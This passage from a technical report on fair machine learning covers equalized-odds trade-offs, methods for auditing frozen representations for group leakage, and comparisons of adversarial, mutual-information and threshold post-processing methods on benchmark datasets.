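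These results should not discourage a developer who wants only equalized odds. The theorem that Matsui Smola and Smola describe as ruling out fair feature learning "as usually posed" applies to features that must satisfy demographic parity as well as equalized odds. With ρ = 0 and no limit on ε, the bound allows any signal up to 1, and a perfect predictor reaches 1. Halving the signal to reduce the selection gap then has no benefit, because the original classifier already satisfies equalized odds.

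Gupta and colleagues' ideal frontier for demographic parity shows the same difference. They start from a perfect predictor and calculate the smallest share of its decisions that must change to meet a given parity gap. If two equally large groups have base rates of 60% and 30%, meeting a parity gap of 0.10 requires changing 10% of decisions. Equalized odds requires no changes, because a perfect predictor already satisfies it.

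*The Pokémon Theorem* covers fairness criteria that each compare the average of some function of the data between two groups. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' distributions differ, satisfying any finite list of these criteria does not rule out violating another. Each criterion checks the difference between the distributions in one direction, so when the data can take infinitely many values, a finite list always leaves other directions unchecked.

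A developer comparing encoders therefore cannot rely on checking a continuous score at only a few thresholds. For the three risk codes in the earlier example, however, two suitable checks per label are enough.

### Computing the frontier with a linear program

For decisions based on a score, Matsui Smola and Smola calculate the frontier directly:

1. Estimate each person's probability of a positive label from X, using a model that did not train on that person.
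2. In each group, draw the approval threshold at random from the observed scores. The variables of the program are the probabilities w(s,t) of using threshold t in group s. They are non-negative and add up to 1 in each group.
3. Write each group's selection, true-positive and false-positive rates as averages of the rates at the individual thresholds. These are linear in w.
4. For each budget b, maximize TPR − FPR subject to ε + ρ ≤ b.

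This is still a linear program despite the absolute values in ε and ρ, because |a − c| ≤ ρ is the same as the two linear constraints a − c ≤ ρ and c − a ≤ ρ. A developer who wants only equalized odds can replace the budget with a limit on ρ.

Suppose the best threshold has a true-positive rate of 80% in group A and 60% in group B, with a false-positive rate of 20% in both. The only other options are to approve everyone or no one. With ρ = 0, the program keeps group B's threshold. In group A, it applies its threshold to two thirds of applicants and, regardless of score, approves 6.7% and refuses the remaining 26.7%. Group A's rates are then also 60% and 20%, and the signal is 0.40 in both groups.

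The signal in group A fell from 0.60, while group B lost nothing. On all 30 combinations of dataset and random split that Matsui Smola and Smola tried, exact equalized odds also allowed as much signal as the best threshold achieved in the less predictable group. If the tolerated gap in the example rises to 0.10, group A, which is easier to predict, can have a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 17.5%, for a signal of 0.525, while group B stays at 0.40.

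The program is a useful reference for a sweep because it needs only one trained model. If the encoders fall far below it, they have probably lost useful information. But unlike many encoders, it uses each person's group at decision time, and it depends on the quality of the score. Another method exceeded it on test data from the Californian census, so only the theoretical line is a true upper limit.

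### How a bad choice looks

A very strong penalty often produces a classifier that gives everyone the same decision, which has no gap but is useless. Gupta and colleagues mention that random representations also satisfy any parity limit. On CelebA, Xu's method had a gap of 0.0002 at its strongest setting, where the objective contains no prediction loss, but its AUROC was 0.500. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

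When one label is rare, a model can fail this way and still have high accuracy. Xu's Bank data record whether customers opened a term deposit, and about 88% did not. Among models with a gap of at most 0.01 (Xu averages the two error-rate differences), an adversarial model had the highest accuracy, 88.1%. But no adversarial model within that limit had an AUROC above 0.52, so a developer who chose the most accurate model would get an almost useless one. Xu's own method had a lower accuracy, 83.0%, but an AUROC of 0.88. Gupta and colleagues compare methods after subtracting the accuracy of always guessing the majority label. A developer can also require a minimum AUROC or TPR − FPR.

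A curve that doubles back is another warning sign. In the example sweep, raising β from 10 to 30 made the classifier both less useful and less fair. The true frontier cannot do this, because the developer can still use the β = 10 model. The cause is usually a training problem, such as an adversary that is undertrained relative to the encoder. Xu observed such curves near zero violation for two adversarial methods on COMPAS. The developer should discard these points, check the training settings, and not report the lost accuracy as a consequence of making the model fairer.

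Small gains can also be noise. When Xu limited the gap to 0.05 on Adult, the five most accurate methods with yes-or-no decisions differed in accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7 points across five data splits. One of the five was an ordinary classifier without S or any fairness penalty. Because the methods shared the same splits, comparing them split by split would be more informative than comparing averages. The average gap can also meet the limit when individual splits do not. For Xu's method, it was 0.031 with a standard deviation of 0.034, so at least one of the five splits must have exceeded the limit.

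Matsui Smola and Smola tested whether their fitted rules stayed on the theoretical line on new data. They could average the gaps of ten fitted rules or measure the gap of a mix that picks one of the ten at random. On Adult and COMPAS, averaging gave a p-value of 0.045, which would usually count as a significant departure from the line, while the mix gave 0.11. They disclose that they adopted the mix after seeing the figures. They had a reason, since noise inflates the average of absolute gaps, but a developer who fixes the measure in advance avoids doubt about whether the results influenced the choice.

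## Auditing a finished representation

An auditor has to judge whether any classifier a bank might train on Z could exceed the agreed equalized odds gap. Trying every classifier is impossible, so the auditor trains several strong ones, attacks the codes directly and estimates how large a gap could have gone undetected in the sample. The developer's validation results are weak evidence, because the developer chose the encoder partly for those results. Luo and colleagues tuned several earlier methods until their parity gaps met a limit on validation data, but many of the resulting models exceeded the limit on test data for the same task.

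### The procedure

The auditor first writes down the largest acceptable equalized odds gap and the minimum acceptable usefulness, and collects labeled data on people whose data was not used to train or choose the encoder. The audit assumes these labels are correct.

1. Freeze the encoder and produce codes exactly as downstream users will receive them, including any random noise. If users can request several codes for the same person, attackers should get as many, because averaging them removes noise.
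2. Split the people into a training part and a measurement part.
3. Standardize each coordinate of the code by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both calculated on the training part. Keep an unscaled copy.
4. Train new classifiers of different strength to predict Y, such as logistic regression, a support vector machine, neural networks with one and two hidden layers, and a random forest.
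5. On the measurement part, record each classifier's true- and false-positive rates by group, its AUROC, and its accuracy beside that of always guessing the majority label.
6. Train new attackers to predict S from the codes, separately for people with each label.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with at least five random seeds, and report the worst gap and the average accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues used the five types of classifier in step 4 and trained them on the same people as the encoder, which leaves more new people for measurement. But an encoder may hide the group better for people in its training data than for everyone else, and classifiers trained only on those people's codes may not reveal the difference. An auditor with enough data should therefore train the classifiers on new people too.

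How fair a representation appears can depend on the classifier used to audit it. Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how much of the achievable region of accuracy and parity it covered, where 1 is ideal. On the Adult census data, LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, scored 0.235 with logistic regression, 0.155 with one hidden layer, 0.105 with two and 0.089 with a random forest. A few LAFTR encoders looked good with linear classifiers, but more flexible classifiers made unfair predictions from the same representations. Gupta and colleagues' own information-based method scored 0.309 with logistic regression and 0.303 with a random forest.

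The accuracy baseline and the AUROC help identify useless classifiers with small gaps. At one setting on Adult, Xu's method had an average gap of 0.018, but its accuracy was 75%, about the same as always guessing a low income, and its AUROC was 0.49.

### Attacking within each label

An attacker's guess is also a decision based on Z, so a bank could copy it. Suppose an attacker guesses "group A" for 60% of group A's repayers and 45% of group B's. A bank that approved the same people would have a 15-point difference in true-positive rates. If balanced accuracy is the average of the attacker's success rates in the two groups, then within each label

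difference in rates = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

A tolerated gap of 0.05 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. With more than two groups, the auditor can run one attack for each pair of groups.

The two encoders from the earlier lending example show why the attack must take the label into account.

| Balanced accuracy of the best attacker | Equal-approval encoder | Equal-error encoder |
|---|---|---|
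| Everyone together | 50% | 59% |
| Repayers only | 55% | 50% |
| Defaulters only | 61% | 50% |
| Equalized odds gap | 0.225 | 0 |

An auditor who ignored the label would pass the equal-approval encoder and reject the equal-error one. Ordinary accuracy can also be misleading when the groups are unbalanced. Even with the equal-approval encoder, guessing "group B" for every code is most accurate for defaulters, so the auditor should give both groups equal total weight when training the attacker.

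The strength of the attacker also matters. Cerrato and colleagues attacked eight methods on six datasets with automated machine learning, which searches over preprocessing steps, model types and settings. They ran about 110,000 such searches. For methods whose encoder added noise or coarsely rounded its output, the attackers' success fell toward chance when the fairness penalty was strong. For the other methods, it often stayed well above chance, even where the classifier's decisions looked fair.

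Cerrato and colleagues suggest that some of those decisions were fair only because the classifier was weak. When group and label are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also tends to treat the groups alike. Their attackers did not condition on the label, so these results concern marginal leakage.

Cerrato and colleagues also recommend testing methods on data with a known distribution, where the right answer is available. An auditor can do something similar by planting a leak, such as an added coordinate that is 0.001 for group A and 0 for group B. Another option is the code from the earlier discussion of adversaries, in which group A's repayers have −1 or +1 and group B's have 0. If the attackers miss a planted leak, their failure to find one in the real codes is weak evidence that none exists.

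### The rescaling experiment

Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary preprocessing could reverse the result of an audit. They examined two adversarial methods. MaxEnt-ARL (2019) trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible, and Adversarial Forgetting (2020) learns a mask that removes parts of the code. Both papers had reported codes with almost no trace of the sensitive attribute on Adult and hardly any loss of accuracy. Their evidence was that a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the codes did poorly.

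Gupta and colleagues repeated this test over a range of penalty strengths. Their attacker had the same architecture as the adversary, a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. On the raw codes, the attacker did no better than always guessing the larger gender group, which would have been right about 68% of the time. They then standardized the codes using only training-set statistics and trained the same architecture again, and it predicted gender easily. Some of the encoders also led to larger parity gaps than an ordinary network trained without a fairness term.

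Standardizing the representation is reversible as long as no coordinate is constant, so I(Z;S|Y), the information Z carries about the group given the label, is the same before and after. The first test had shown only that this information was hard for that attacker to learn.

Scale can cause this. Suppose a coordinate is normally distributed in each group, with a standard deviation of 0.001 and an average of −0.001 in group A and +0.001 in group B. A network with weights of ordinary size gives almost the same output for everyone, and the gradients for this coordinate are so small that training may end before the network learns to use it. After standardization, the two averages are 1.4 units apart, and a threshold at zero identifies the group correctly 84% of the time.

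Scale may not be the whole explanation. Batch normalization standardizes a network's inputs during training, so an adversary with it should detect such a coordinate. But when Gupta and colleagues added it after the adversary's input and its hidden layer, the results hardly changed. A remaining difference is that the adversary trains on codes that keep changing, while an auditor's attacker can train on a frozen encoder's codes for as long as necessary. In these experiments, the MaxEnt-ARL adversary took one step per encoder update and the Adversarial Forgetting adversary took ten.

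### Fair decisions from unfair scores

On CelebA, the label was whether the person in a photograph was smiling, and the sensitive attribute was gender. Several methods made decisions that looked fair even though the scores behind them still depended on gender. Xu calls this a masking effect.

Xu measured the gap once from average predicted probabilities and once from yes-or-no decisions. The threshold for the decisions came from the training data and maximized accuracy minus a multiple of the gap. Judged by probabilities, no setting of adversarial debiasing or *FR-Train* brought the gap down to 0.05. Judged by decisions, adversarial debiasing reached 0.008 and *FR-Train* reached 0.002. (These gaps average the two error-rate differences.)

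Both models ranked photographs well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but their decisions were only 64% and 53% accurate. Always guessing "not smiling" would be right about 52% of the time. The thresholds must have been so extreme that most people received the same decision, which leaves little room for an equalized odds gap. A downstream user who moved the threshold to recover the lost accuracy would probably widen the gap again.

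Xu reports masking on the census occupation data as well. The decision there is the occupation with the highest probability, which hides any difference in probabilities that doesn't change the top choice. Suppose a model gives nurses in one group a 50% probability of being nurses and nurses in another group 30%. If "nurse" is the top choice for all of them, the decisions are identical, but a recruiter who ranked candidates by probability would favor the first group.

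The auditor should compare the groups' average scores within each label and find the threshold with the largest gap. Both checks are necessary because groups with equal averages can still have different shares of scores above a threshold. The auditor should choose the threshold using the training part of the data, so that the measurement part gives an unbiased estimate of the gap at that threshold.

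### How much a sample can show

Suppose the measurement part contains 100 repayers from group B and 400 from group A, and the true-positive rates are near 80%. The standard error of the difference is

√( 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 400 ) = 0.045,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±0.09. A measured difference of 0.05 is therefore compatible with anything from −0.04 to 0.14. Even if the true rates were equal, the measured gap would average 0.036, because chance differences in either direction count as a gap.

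| Repayers in the smaller group | Repayers in the larger group | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | ±0.088 |
| 100 | 10,000 | ±0.079 |
| 310 | 1,240 | ±0.050 |
| 1,750 | 7,000 | ±0.021 |

The size of the smaller group limits how precisely the equalized odds gap can be estimated, so adding more people from the larger group hardly helps. Running more seeds doesn't help either, because every run uses the same people. It only shows how much the result varies between training runs.

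A representation should pass only if the whole interval lies within the tolerated gap. With a tolerance of 0.05, it can never pass with the samples in the first two rows, even if the measured difference is zero. If the true difference is 0.02, it has about an 80% chance of passing with the sample in the last row.

Testing many classifiers doesn't weaken this rule. If one classifier's true gap exceeds the limit, its interval has at most a 2.5% chance of falling inside the limit, however many others the auditor tests. But testing more classifiers does make false failures more likely. If ten classifiers had true gaps exactly at the limit and independent errors, at least one interval would lie entirely above the limit 22% of the time. The auditor should confirm an apparent failure on new people or use wider intervals.

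An audit of this kind is hardly possible on the occupation data, because a test set with a fifth of the people has only about three people for each combination of occupation and racial group.

### What certificates add

A certificate is a high-probability upper bound on the gap of any downstream classifier. Testing a list of trained classifiers can't establish such a bound. FARE, a method from 2023, provides certificates by restricting the representation to a finite set of codes. With few enough codes, the auditor can find the worst classifier by counting how often each code occurs in each group, because that classifier gives a positive prediction for exactly the codes that are more common in one group. The only remaining uncertainty is sampling error.

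In Luo and colleagues' experiments, FARE usually kept parity gaps within the limit, but its certificates were often several times larger than the limit. A certificate of 0.20 doesn't help an auditor whose limit is 0.05, even if the actual gap is small.

The guarantee of FRG, the method Luo and colleagues (2025) propose, assumes that the adversary is optimal, that people are independent draws from one population, and that the sample is large enough for a t-test. Luo and colleagues mention that Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test and remove the last assumption, but it gives a wider margin. With 100 repayers from each group and true-positive rates of 80%, the 95% margin on the difference between the rates would grow from ±0.11 to ±0.27.

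The experiments support the method but can't confirm its exact confidence level. With 20 encoders trained per setting and an allowed failure probability of 10%, a method met the target if it had at most two violations. A method with a true failure rate of 20% would also meet the target about one time in five.

Both certificates concern demographic parity, so the auditor still needs attacks within each label or a certificate that conditions on the label.

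A neural estimate of mutual information is weaker evidence than a certificate. Most such estimates are lower bounds, like an adversary's loss, and Xu notes that an unsuitable or poorly trained network can make them systematically too low. Even a correct estimate can be falsely reassuring, because a small leakage in nats can allow a large gap. A high estimate on new people is good evidence of a leak, but a low one may only mean that the network missed it.

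### Reusing the same people

The margins above assume that the measurement data did not influence the encoder. If a developer audits an encoder, adjusts it and audits it again on the same people, the encoder can gradually fit their peculiarities. Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, put a limit on the resulting error. For n people in two groups with population shares p_A and p_B, they prove that

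average of |measured parity gap − true parity gap| ≤ (1/p_A + 1/p_B) × √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ).

Here κ is the information, in nats, that the final model contains about those people's inputs and groups. κ is zero if the model never depended on them. In a process with several rounds, κ is at most the sum of the information gained in each round.

Choosing one of 30 encoders by their audit results reveals at most ln 30 = 3.4 nats about the audit data, provided that the encoders did not depend on that data. The limits below assume 10,000 people and groups of equal size.

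| Use of the audit results | Largest κ | Limit on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.024 |
| One choice among 30 encoders | 3.4 | 0.057 |
| Ten rounds of such choices | 34 | 0.167 |

These are worst cases, and the actual error may be much smaller. But after ten rounds, the theorem no longer supports a claim that the gap is below 0.05.

Zamani and colleagues warn that published validation scores and results by group also count toward the total, which is a reason to tell the developer as little as possible. A pass-or-fail answer conveys at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats, while a report with ten gaps, each rounded to two decimals, can convey up to 46 nats. Limiting what the model retains about people's groups is not enough, because the model could still memorize the rest of their files.

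The theorem covers demographic parity, but the same proof works for true-positive rates. The formula then uses the share of all people who are in group A and repaid instead of p_A, with the same change for group B, and κ must include information about the labels. If all four combinations of group and label are equally common, every limit in the table doubles. The limits also grow when a group is rare. For parity, they are almost three times as large when a group's share is 10% instead of 50%.

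### Pass/fail checklist

| Check | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nobody in the measurement part influenced the encoder, its settings or an earlier audit | The developer has already used these people or seen results on them |
| Usefulness | The best classifier beats the majority-label baseline and reaches the minimum AUROC | It does no better than the baseline |
| Decisions | For every classifier and seed, the 95% intervals for both error-rate differences lie within the tolerated gap | A confirmed interval lies entirely outside it |
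| Scores | The same holds for average scores within each label and for decisions at the worst threshold | The gap is small only at the developer's chosen threshold |
| Attackers | Within each label, on raw and standardized codes, the interval for 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 stays within the tolerated gap | Any attacker's confirmed interval lies entirely above it |
| Planted leak | The attackers find it | They miss it, so the attack results don't count |
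| Certificate, if the developer offers one | It covers equalized odds for the label in use, and its limit is no larger than the tolerated gap | It covers only parity or rests on an untested adversary |

The encoder passes only if every applicable row passes. If an interval crosses the limit, the result is inconclusive and the auditor needs data from more people, especially from the smallest combination of group and label. After a failure, the developer can submit a new encoder, but the auditor should test it on data from new people.

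## Measured results against adversarial and post-processing methods

In recent experiments, a direct penalty on conditional leakage beats adversarial training when the allowed gap is close to zero. This advantage often shrinks when a larger gap is allowed, and some of it may come from poorly tuned adversaries. In the largest study of tabular data, adjusting the decision thresholds of one ordinary model did at least as well as every fairness method in the comparison, but this requires knowing each person's group at decision time. Almost none of these experiments test new classifiers on a frozen representation, which is how fair representations are meant to be used.

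### Xu's comparison on five datasets

Xu compared the plug-in penalty on I(Ŷ;S|Y) with six other methods. All the neural methods used the same network with two hidden layers, optimizer and five cross-validation folds. The reported gap is the average of the between-group differences in false-positive and false-negative rates, so it measures equalized odds, but it can be as little as half the larger difference.

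The rival methods were:

- adversarial debiasing, in which a second network predicts S from the last hidden layer
- *FR-Train*, reduced to its fairness discriminator, which predicts S from the model's output and the true label
- InfoFair, a contrastive estimate of leakage, which Xu adapted from demographic parity to equalized odds
- Fair Dummy, in which a discriminator tries to tell people's real groups from dummy groups drawn at random given the label
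- FairDRO, which gives more weight to combinations of group and label with a high loss
- exponentiated-gradient reductions, which turn the fairness constraint into a series of reweighted classification problems

The first of these penalizes marginal leakage because its adversary does not receive the label, so it is not really an equalized odds method. Xu cites Madras and colleagues for this baseline, but their adversary does receive the label when the target is equalized odds.

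The table gives the highest AUROC that each method reached within a limit on the gap, calculated from predicted probabilities. The first number in each cell is for a limit of 0.01, and the second is for a limit of 0.05 (0.02 on Bank). A dash means that no setting met the limit.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in penalty | 0.793 / 0.798 | 0.697 / 0.697 | 0.880 / 0.914 | 0.894 / 0.920 |
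| Fair Dummy | 0.736 / 0.801 | 0.688 / 0.701 | 0.623 / 0.908 | – / – |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.599 / 0.599 | 0.500 / 0.703 | 0.518 / 0.901 | – / – |
| *FR-Train* | 0.511 / 0.511 | – / 0.696 | 0.507 / 0.909 | – / – |
| InfoFair | – / 0.450 | – / 0.699 | – / 0.844 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| FairDRO | – / 0.795 | – / 0.695 | – / – | – / 0.919 |

At the strict limit, the plug-in penalty is best on all four datasets, and both adversarial methods are nearly useless. At the looser limit, all six methods are within 0.008 of each other on COMPAS, with the adversary slightly ahead. On Bank, four of the six are within 0.013 of each other. The two adversarial methods still fail on Adult and CelebA.

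The failure on Adult looks like a training problem. An ordinary network that did not receive S had a gap of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.793, far better than either adversarial method within the looser limit. The selected penalty weights also suggest that the adversarial methods were tuned with a coarser search on some datasets, which can easily skip the useful range. On Adult and Bank, the weights are all powers of √10, such as 1, 3.16 and 100, whereas on COMPAS, where adversarial debiasing did well, they are multiples of 0.1.

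On Bank, where S is marital status, removing the last of the equalized odds gap sharply lowers AUROC. Xu describes a steep "knee" in the trade-off as conditional leakage approaches zero. Lowering the plug-in model's gap from 0.017 to 0.007 reduced its AUROC from 0.914 to 0.880. A similar reduction on Adult, from 0.015 to 0.008, lowered AUROC by only 0.0002. On COMPAS, even under the loosest limit on the gap, the plug-in model with the highest AUROC had a gap of 0.007. A bank with data like the Bank dataset could keep most of its predictive performance by tolerating a gap of 0.02, but would lose much more of it by insisting on 0.01.

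### Probabilities and decisions give different rankings

The plug-in penalty has less of an advantage when Xu turns the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. On CelebA with a gap of at most 0.05, the reductions method was the most accurate at 84.3%, followed by FairDRO at 84.0% and the plug-in penalty at 83.5%. *FR-Train* and adversarial debiasing reached about 81%. The standard deviations for the top three methods were 0.2 to 0.3 points.

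On COMPAS, the only plug-in model whose decisions met the 0.05 limit was 50.2% accurate, about the same as random guessing. The most accurate method within that limit, Fair Dummy, reached 57.9%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

Sampling noise probably explains much of this. The COMPAS data cover 5,278 people, so each test fold has about 264 people for each combination of group and label. If a classifier's true error rates are equal across groups and near 50%, the measured difference between two samples of that size still averages about 0.035. Even a fair, useful classifier therefore can't be expected to have an average measured gap below 0.02. A classifier can get below that by giving everyone the same decision, and the models that met the two strictest limits were all at or close to chance accuracy. Differences in average probability are less noisy. If individual probabilities have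 a standard deviation of 0.15 within each combination, the expected difference is only about 0.010.

The occupation data show smaller differences between methods. With conditional leakage of at most 0.005 nats, the plug-in model and *FR-Train* both gave the correct occupation an average probability of 8.7%, compared with 8.2% for InfoFair, 5.5% for adversarial debiasing and 5% for uniform guessing. Xu also ran a version that kept people with missing values, which increased the dataset from 2,576 people to 575,989, and *FR-Train* was a strong competitor there. *FR-Train*'s discriminator receives the label, so an adversary with the right inputs and enough data may do about as well as the direct penalty.

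Some details of the protocol make the comparison less conclusive:

- Xu selected each method's best setting using the same test folds that provide the reported results. This flatters every method, especially those with many settings or noisy results.
- The plug-in penalty and InfoFair both use gradient balancing, without which the plug-in penalty itself did much worse on the occupation data. The objectives Xu gives for the adversarial methods don't include this step.
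- On Adult, the reductions method has exactly the same gap, accuracy and AUROC as the ordinary network without S when Xu evaluates probabilities. These results therefore say nothing about whether reductions work.

### A Cauchy-Schwarz penalty against an adversary

Liu and colleagues reported a much larger advantage over an adversary, using their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty on Adult with gender as the sensitive attribute and averaging results over ten data splits. Their "EO" metric is equal opportunity, which measures only the difference in true-positive rates, so a difference in false-positive rates would not affect it. Their penalty also isn't based on mutual information and doesn't condition on the label.

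| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Difference in true-positive rates, points | Parity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 85.6% | 0.908 | 8.4 ± 3.2 | 16.5 ± 0.9 |
| Penalty on the parity gap | 82.4% | 0.869 | 20.2 ± 1.1 | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| Penalty on I(Ŷ;S) | 81.8% | 0.854 | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 0.831 | 14.2 ± 8.6 | 16.3 ± 7.5 |
| Post-processing | 80.3% | 0.844 | 2.1 ± 1.4 | 5.8 ± 1.7 |
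| Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | 83.0% | 0.908 | 2.4 ± 1.2 | 2.1 ± 0.9 |

The adversary lowered accuracy by four points without changing the parity gap, so it did not achieve fairness by either measure. Bad training is a more likely explanation than a general limit of adversaries, because the adversary of Zhang and colleagues, which received the true label, greatly reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult with only a small loss of accuracy.

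The two parity methods nearly eliminated the parity gap but made the true-positive rates less equal, which the theory allows when a penalty ignores the label.

The Cauchy-Schwarz result also depends on the decision threshold, and another threshold could give a much larger gap. In a separate table for Adult, Liu and colleagues report that the average scores of high-earning men and women still differed by 15 points under their penalty, while decisions at the chosen threshold differed by only about two points.

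### Mutual information and adversaries on medical images

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) compared mutual-information minimization with adversarial training under the same protocol on two datasets. One contains 3,300 maps of the retina, which the models used to detect glaucoma. The other contains 82,282 chest X-rays with three possible diagnoses. All methods used the same network architecture on a given dataset, and each experiment used six random seeds. The sensitive attributes were age, race and sex.

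Their measure of unfairness uses ratios:

disparity = 1 − ½ ( lowest TPR / highest TPR + lowest FPR / highest FPR ),

where the lowest and highest rates are across groups. It is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, but it can rank classifiers differently from the equalized odds gap. Suppose the true-positive rates are equal. False-positive rates of 2% and 4% then give a disparity of 0.25 and a gap of 0.02, while rates of 20% and 30% give a disparity of 0.17 and a gap of 0.10.

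| Method | Retina: disparity | Retina: change in AUROC | X-ray: disparity | X-ray: change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| Adversarial training | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Mutual-information minimization | 0.252 | −0.061 | 0.165 | −0.022 |
| Worst-group penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The disparities are averages over the three attributes. On the X-rays, the adversary was about as fair as mutual-information minimization and lost less than half as much AUROC. On the retina data, mutual-information minimization was fairer on average but lost almost eight times as much AUROC. Nearly all of its advantage came from age, where its disparity was 0.258, compared with 0.370 for the adversary. The adversary was slightly fairer for race.

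Kurian and colleagues suggest that removing demographic information separately for each attribute can remove information needed for diagnosis. This would be a particular problem for a marginal penalty, because glaucoma and heart disease become more common with age. A penalty on conditional leakage would let the model keep the age information that the diagnosis accounts for.

The researchers' own method performed best in the table. In every batch, it finds the group whose sick patients have the lowest average predicted probability and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalizes the model when sick patients in the first group do not score above healthy patients, or when healthy patients in the second do not score below sick ones. It uses the labels directly and does not estimate any information quantity.

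The table has only one setting per method, so it does not show how each method could trade AUROC for fairness. A weaker mutual-information penalty might have kept AUROC higher while remaining fairer than the adversarial method on the retina data. Kurian and colleagues tuned the weights of their own penalty on validation data and don't describe an equivalent search for the other methods.

### Earlier comparisons

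Earlier benchmarks of information-based encoders focus mostly on demographic parity. Gupta and colleagues report area scores that favor their own method over LAFTR, but these scores measure only accuracy and parity, so they don't show which method has the smaller equalized odds gap. The Conditional Fairness Bottleneck also targets parity, and adjusting its penalty controlled the equalized odds gap on COMPAS but not on Adult.

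*Learning Controllable Fair Representations* reports summed gaps on Adult of 0.123 for its own method and 0.074 for LAFTR. These figures don't show which method is better, because the paper's own method also had to limit other leakages.

### Adjusting thresholds after training

Post-processing, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, is the simplest alternative to a fair representation. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether more complicated methods improve on it. They trained 11,000 models in 11 evaluation scenarios, mainly on five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey with 0.6 to 2.3 million people each. The main experiments used race, with four groups, as the sensitive attribute. They measured the largest difference in true- or false-positive rates between any two groups, which matches the equalized odds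 gap in this report.

Cruz and Hardt identified two reasons why earlier comparisons had made post-processing look worse than it is. Researchers often required post-processing to equalize error rates exactly but allowed other methods a small gap. The other methods also often started from a better model. Cruz and Hardt solved the first problem with a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap r, and the second with a step they call unprocessing.

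Unprocessing takes a fair model's scores and chooses group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring the equalized odds gap. Suppose a fairness method has 79% accuracy and a gap of 0.03, while an ordinary model has 82% and 0.15, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy to only 80.5%, the ordinary model has the better scores. Adjusting the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is also 0.03 will then usually give at least 79% accuracy.

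The procedure for each dataset was as follows.

1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data. These came from 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random choices of settings for each.
2. Unprocess every model on validation data and select the most accurate one, ignoring fairness.
3. Find the best thresholds for that one model at each permitted gap, in steps of 0.01.
4. Compare the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

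Post-processing the single selected model matched or beat all 1,000 models at every level of fairness. The study tested only one representation method, by Zemel and colleagues, which could reach small gaps but lost a lot of accuracy. The reductions method was one of the strongest competing methods, but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

The study tested neither adversarial training nor a mutual-information penalty, so it doesn't rank them directly. There is still a theoretical reason to expect a similar result. Hardt and colleagues proved that if a model's scores are close to the true probabilities, post-processing them gives a predictor close to the best possible one with equal error rates. Cruz and Hardt think that gradient-boosted trees produce such scores on tabular data. If they do, a bottleneck encoder would have little room to do better. Cruz and Hardt did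 not test images or text, where scores may be further from the true probabilities.

Liu and colleagues' result appears to contradict this, since post-processing was about three points less accurate than their own penalty at a similar difference in true-positive rates. But they did not match the two methods' underlying scores, as unprocessing would. If their post-processing also equalized false-positive rates, it gave up accuracy for a form of fairness that their measure does not include. Xu also describes a post-processing baseline but does not report it in the results tables.

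### Fair features below the attainable frontier

Matsui Smola and Smola compared fair-feature encoders with the best trade-off that group thresholds can achieve. They trained an adversarial encoder, a variational autoencoder with a kernel penalty, and the method of Zemel and colleagues on ten random splits each of Adult, COMPAS and Californian census data. For every setting, they trained a logistic regression on the features and measured TPR − FPR. Most encoders were well below the theoretical limit. The threshold rules from their linear program followed the limit closely up to the largest signal compatible with equal error rates.

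This result is less damaging to equalized odds encoders than it looks:

- The measure of unfairness includes the gap in selection rates, which equalized odds does not limit.
- The encoders' fairness penalties compare the groups overall, without separating people by label. None of the three penalizes conditional leakage.
- The logistic regression used a fixed threshold of one half, which is a poor way to maximize TPR − FPR when only a quarter of people have a positive label, as in Adult. The linear program chose its thresholds for that purpose.
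- The linear program used scores from boosted trees or a neural network, whichever predicted better, while the encoders had only a linear classifier.

The last two differences also affect a developer who wants only equalized odds. A fair test would use the same kind of final classifier for both approaches and tune the thresholds of both.

### When post-processing is not a substitute

Post-processing needs every applicant's group at decision time and corrects only one classifier. An encoder that uses only X and has little conditional leakage avoids both limitations.

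However, the recent benchmark winners lack this advantage. The penalties of Xu and Liu and colleagues act on the output of one model, and both formulations allow S as an input. A lender who can supply S to the model already has what post-processing requires, so threshold adjustment is the natural baseline.

Testing the advantage of a fair representation requires freezing the encoder and training new classifiers on its codes. The closest result for equalized odds is still a 2018 experiment by Madras and colleagues, in which an adversary on the representation made classifiers for new tasks fairer, while an adversary on the output did not. A similar test of a penalty on I(Z;S|Y), with post-processed classifiers as a baseline, would be more useful than another comparison of single models on the Adult dataset.

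### Objective, tuning, metric and data

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the objective matters, because they changed only the penalty and held the network and training procedure fixed. A marginal penalty, on I(Ŷ;S), reduced the equal opportunity gap (the difference in true-positive rates) for eight of their ten combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. With gender as the attribute, it increased the gap by 48% on Adult and 113% on census income data.

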